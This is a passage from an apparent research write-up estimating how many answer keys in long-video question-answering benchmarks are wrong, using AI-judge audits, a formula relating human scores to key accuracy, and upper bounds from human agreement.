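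HourVideo needs a different calculation because Gemini's 21% accuracy there is close to chance. A model that guesses among five options fails on about 80% of questions whether the marked answer is right or wrong, so its failures are close to a random sample of the benchmark. The 17.0% therefore directly estimates the share of all questions that the judges would fault, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

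### How the judges could go wrong

Thirty-two frames from an average LVBench video are more than two minutes apart, and 128 frames are 32 seconds apart, so both samples can easily miss a short clue segment. The audit has a separate category for cases where the frames missed the evidence, which make up 16% of failures on LVBench and 24% on LongVideoBench. But if the frames show nothing to support the marked answer and something that seems to support another, a judge could easily classify the failure as an answer-key error.

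Many of LongVideoBench's questions also refer to a subtitle, which the judges could read only if it appeared in a frame, so some of the seven answers they faulted may be correct.

AI judges can also reject an answer because it is unusual. In one question, the video plays a butterfly's emergence backwards, and the marked answer is that the butterfly turns back into an insect in the cocoon. Claude Opus 5, which also served as a judge, chose the ordinary direction when it answered from a fixed set of frames, and got the question right only when it had tools for inspecting the video. If it made that mistake as a judge, it would count a correct marked answer as wrong. But the judges seem to have handled such clips correctly at least some of the time, since they attributed none of 42 failures on AoTBench, a benchmark that includes reversed videos, to the annotation.

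Some faults can be found without watching the videos. Song and colleagues found 282 questions with conflicting labels in CAViAR, a benchmark about accidents. Some VidPair-Halluc questions ask for the order of several events, but each option names only one event and the key is a single letter, so no option can be a complete answer. VF-Eval has 1,826 yes-or-no questions, and the marked answer to every one is yes. Those answers may all be correct, but anyone who notices the pattern can get full marks on those questions.

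### Wrong answers among the hardest questions

Wrong answers are much more common among the questions that models find hardest. To build a set of 840 difficult questions, Song and colleagues started with those on which small models with limited information came nowhere near the marked answer. Models behave the same way when the marked answer is wrong. Claude Opus 5 then compared the marked answers with the video, using up to 512 frames:

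| Verdict | Hardest 840 | Next 2,095 |
|---|---|---|
| Another option is visibly correct | 205 (24%) | 409 (20%) |
| Short video, but the frames do not settle it | 127 (15%) | 396 (19%) |
| Depends on a definition or personal judgment | 40 (5%) | 82 (4%) |
| Kept | 468 (56%) | 1,208 (58%) |

The 24% and 20% rates are far higher than should be expected across a whole benchmark, because these questions came from the extreme end of a pool of more than 63,000. They do show that filtering for difficulty can select questions whose marked answers are wrong.

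The final set includes 219 questions about videos of a minute or longer whose marked answers did not pass the check, because the frames neither confirmed nor contradicted them.

It can be hard to tell a difficult question from a mislabelled one. One question in the final set, about a five-minute recording of someone walking through a furniture store, asks how many price tags the person has touched since closing a nightstand drawer. The marked answer is 4, but three of the strongest AI systems all chose 1, even with tools for searching the video. They may have missed the same three touches, or the annotator may have miscounted.

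### The effect on a human score

Wrong keys lower human scores by slightly less than one might expect, because people who make a mistake sometimes land on the wrong answer that the key has marked. Let a be the share of questions on which people choose the answer that is really right, e the share of questions with a wrong key, and k the number of options. If people's mistakes have nothing to do with the annotators', and they spread them evenly over the wrong options, their expected agreement with the key is

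a(1 − e) + e(1 − a) / (k − 1)

The first term is the share of questions where the key is correct and people choose the right answer, and the second is the share where the key is wrong and people choose the same wrong answer. If a is 0.90, e is 0.05 and each question has five options, the terms are 0.855 and 0.001, and the score is 85.6%. That is 4.4 points lower than it would be with no wrong keys.

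The formula treats people and the answer key alike. Writing b for the key's accuracy, 1 − e, turns it into

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

and swapping a and b changes nothing. People who are right 90% of the time, tested against a key that is 95% correct, score 85.6%. So do people who are right 95% of the time, tested against a key that is only 90% correct. The overall score can't separate these two cases.

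This matters most for counting questions, because the annotator has to do the same tedious job as the participant. On VideoOdyssey's picture questions, people matched the key 74.3% of the time on counting, their lowest score for any task, compared with 96.4% on questions about when something happens. If annotators and participants were equally good at counting, each could be right about 86% of the time and they would still match only 74.3% of the time. The annotators were probably better than that, since they could rewatch the video freely and experts reviewed their answers. Even so, the 25.7% of answers that didn't match the key shouldn't all be counted as participants' mistakes.

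### The most that could be wrong

A human score sets an upper limit on e, the share of wrong keys in the questions people answered. Under the formula, agreement is highest when people answer every question correctly, and it then equals 1 − e, so e can't exceed one minus their score.

This limit is tightest under the viewing conditions that gave people their best score, so the table uses the watch-first result for EgoSchema and the passage-only result for CG-Bench. Its last column drops the assumption that people's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. If a share q of participants choose the marked answer when it is wrong, the limit becomes

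e ≤ (1 − score) / (1 − q)

| Benchmark | Human score | Limit if mistakes are unrelated | Limit if q is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1h-walk VQA | 99.64% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| LVBench | 94.4% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| CG-Bench | 92.2% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| HourVideo | 85.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| VideoOdyssey, pictures only | 84.4% | 15.6% | 31.2% |
| VideoOdyssey, pictures and sound | 80.7% | 19.3% | 38.6% |
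| EgoSchema | 76.2% | 23.8% | 47.6% |

A q of one half is realistic for at least one kind of label error, in which two options are equally right but the key accepts only one. About half of careful viewers will choose the accepted one, so the error lowers measured accuracy only half as much as an outright wrong key would. Participants can also make the same outright mistakes as an annotator.

The limit for 1h-walk VQA is the strongest because 0.4% of its 70 questions is less than one question. A wrong answer could remain marked as correct only if seven or eight of the ten participants who saw the question agreed with it. These 70 questions are the whole benchmark, so there is no untested part where errors could be more common.

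The other limits are weaker than they look:

- Most cover only a sample. Allowing for sampling error, LVBench's limit rises to about 8% if people gave the fewest answers that fit the published scores, and HourVideo's rises to about 21%. HourVideo's could be higher still if its experts happened to get well-made questions.
- Prior exposure can hide wrong keys. Video-MME-v2's reviewers had it, and LVBench's participants may have had it too.
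- Agreement also looks too high if researchers correct the key after seeing people's answers and then score the same answers against it.

Comparing these limits with the 2026 audit gives a rough check on both. The audit's tables imply that at least 8.1% of LVBench's answers and 7.3% of Video-MME-v2's are faulty, which is more than the human scores allow if mistakes are unrelated. Using a separate run in which Gemini scored higher lowers both estimates to about 6%, still above the limits. At the audit's rate of 17.0% for HourVideo, even a perfect viewer would score 83%, two points below the experts' score. All these differences are within the margins of error, but they are in the same direction for all three benchmarks, so the AI judges may well have marked some correct answers as faulty.

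If only 3.3% of EgoSchema's marked answers are wrong, people who matched them 76.2% of the time were right about 79% of the time, and label errors explain very little of their low score. This conclusion would change if Gemini agreed with many of the wrong answers, or if people disagreed with the marked answers mostly because several options were defensible.

Rewatching the videos for the questions on which people and the answer key disagreed could settle much of this. For HourVideo, that means about 32 of the 213 questions, if the experts answered each one once. Watching a whole recording for each disputed question, at 46 minutes per video, would take about 24 hours. At 8.5 minutes per question, the average for the walking-tour participants, it would take less than five hours. The checkers would also need to review some of the other 181 questions to find any that the experts and the key both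 got wrong.
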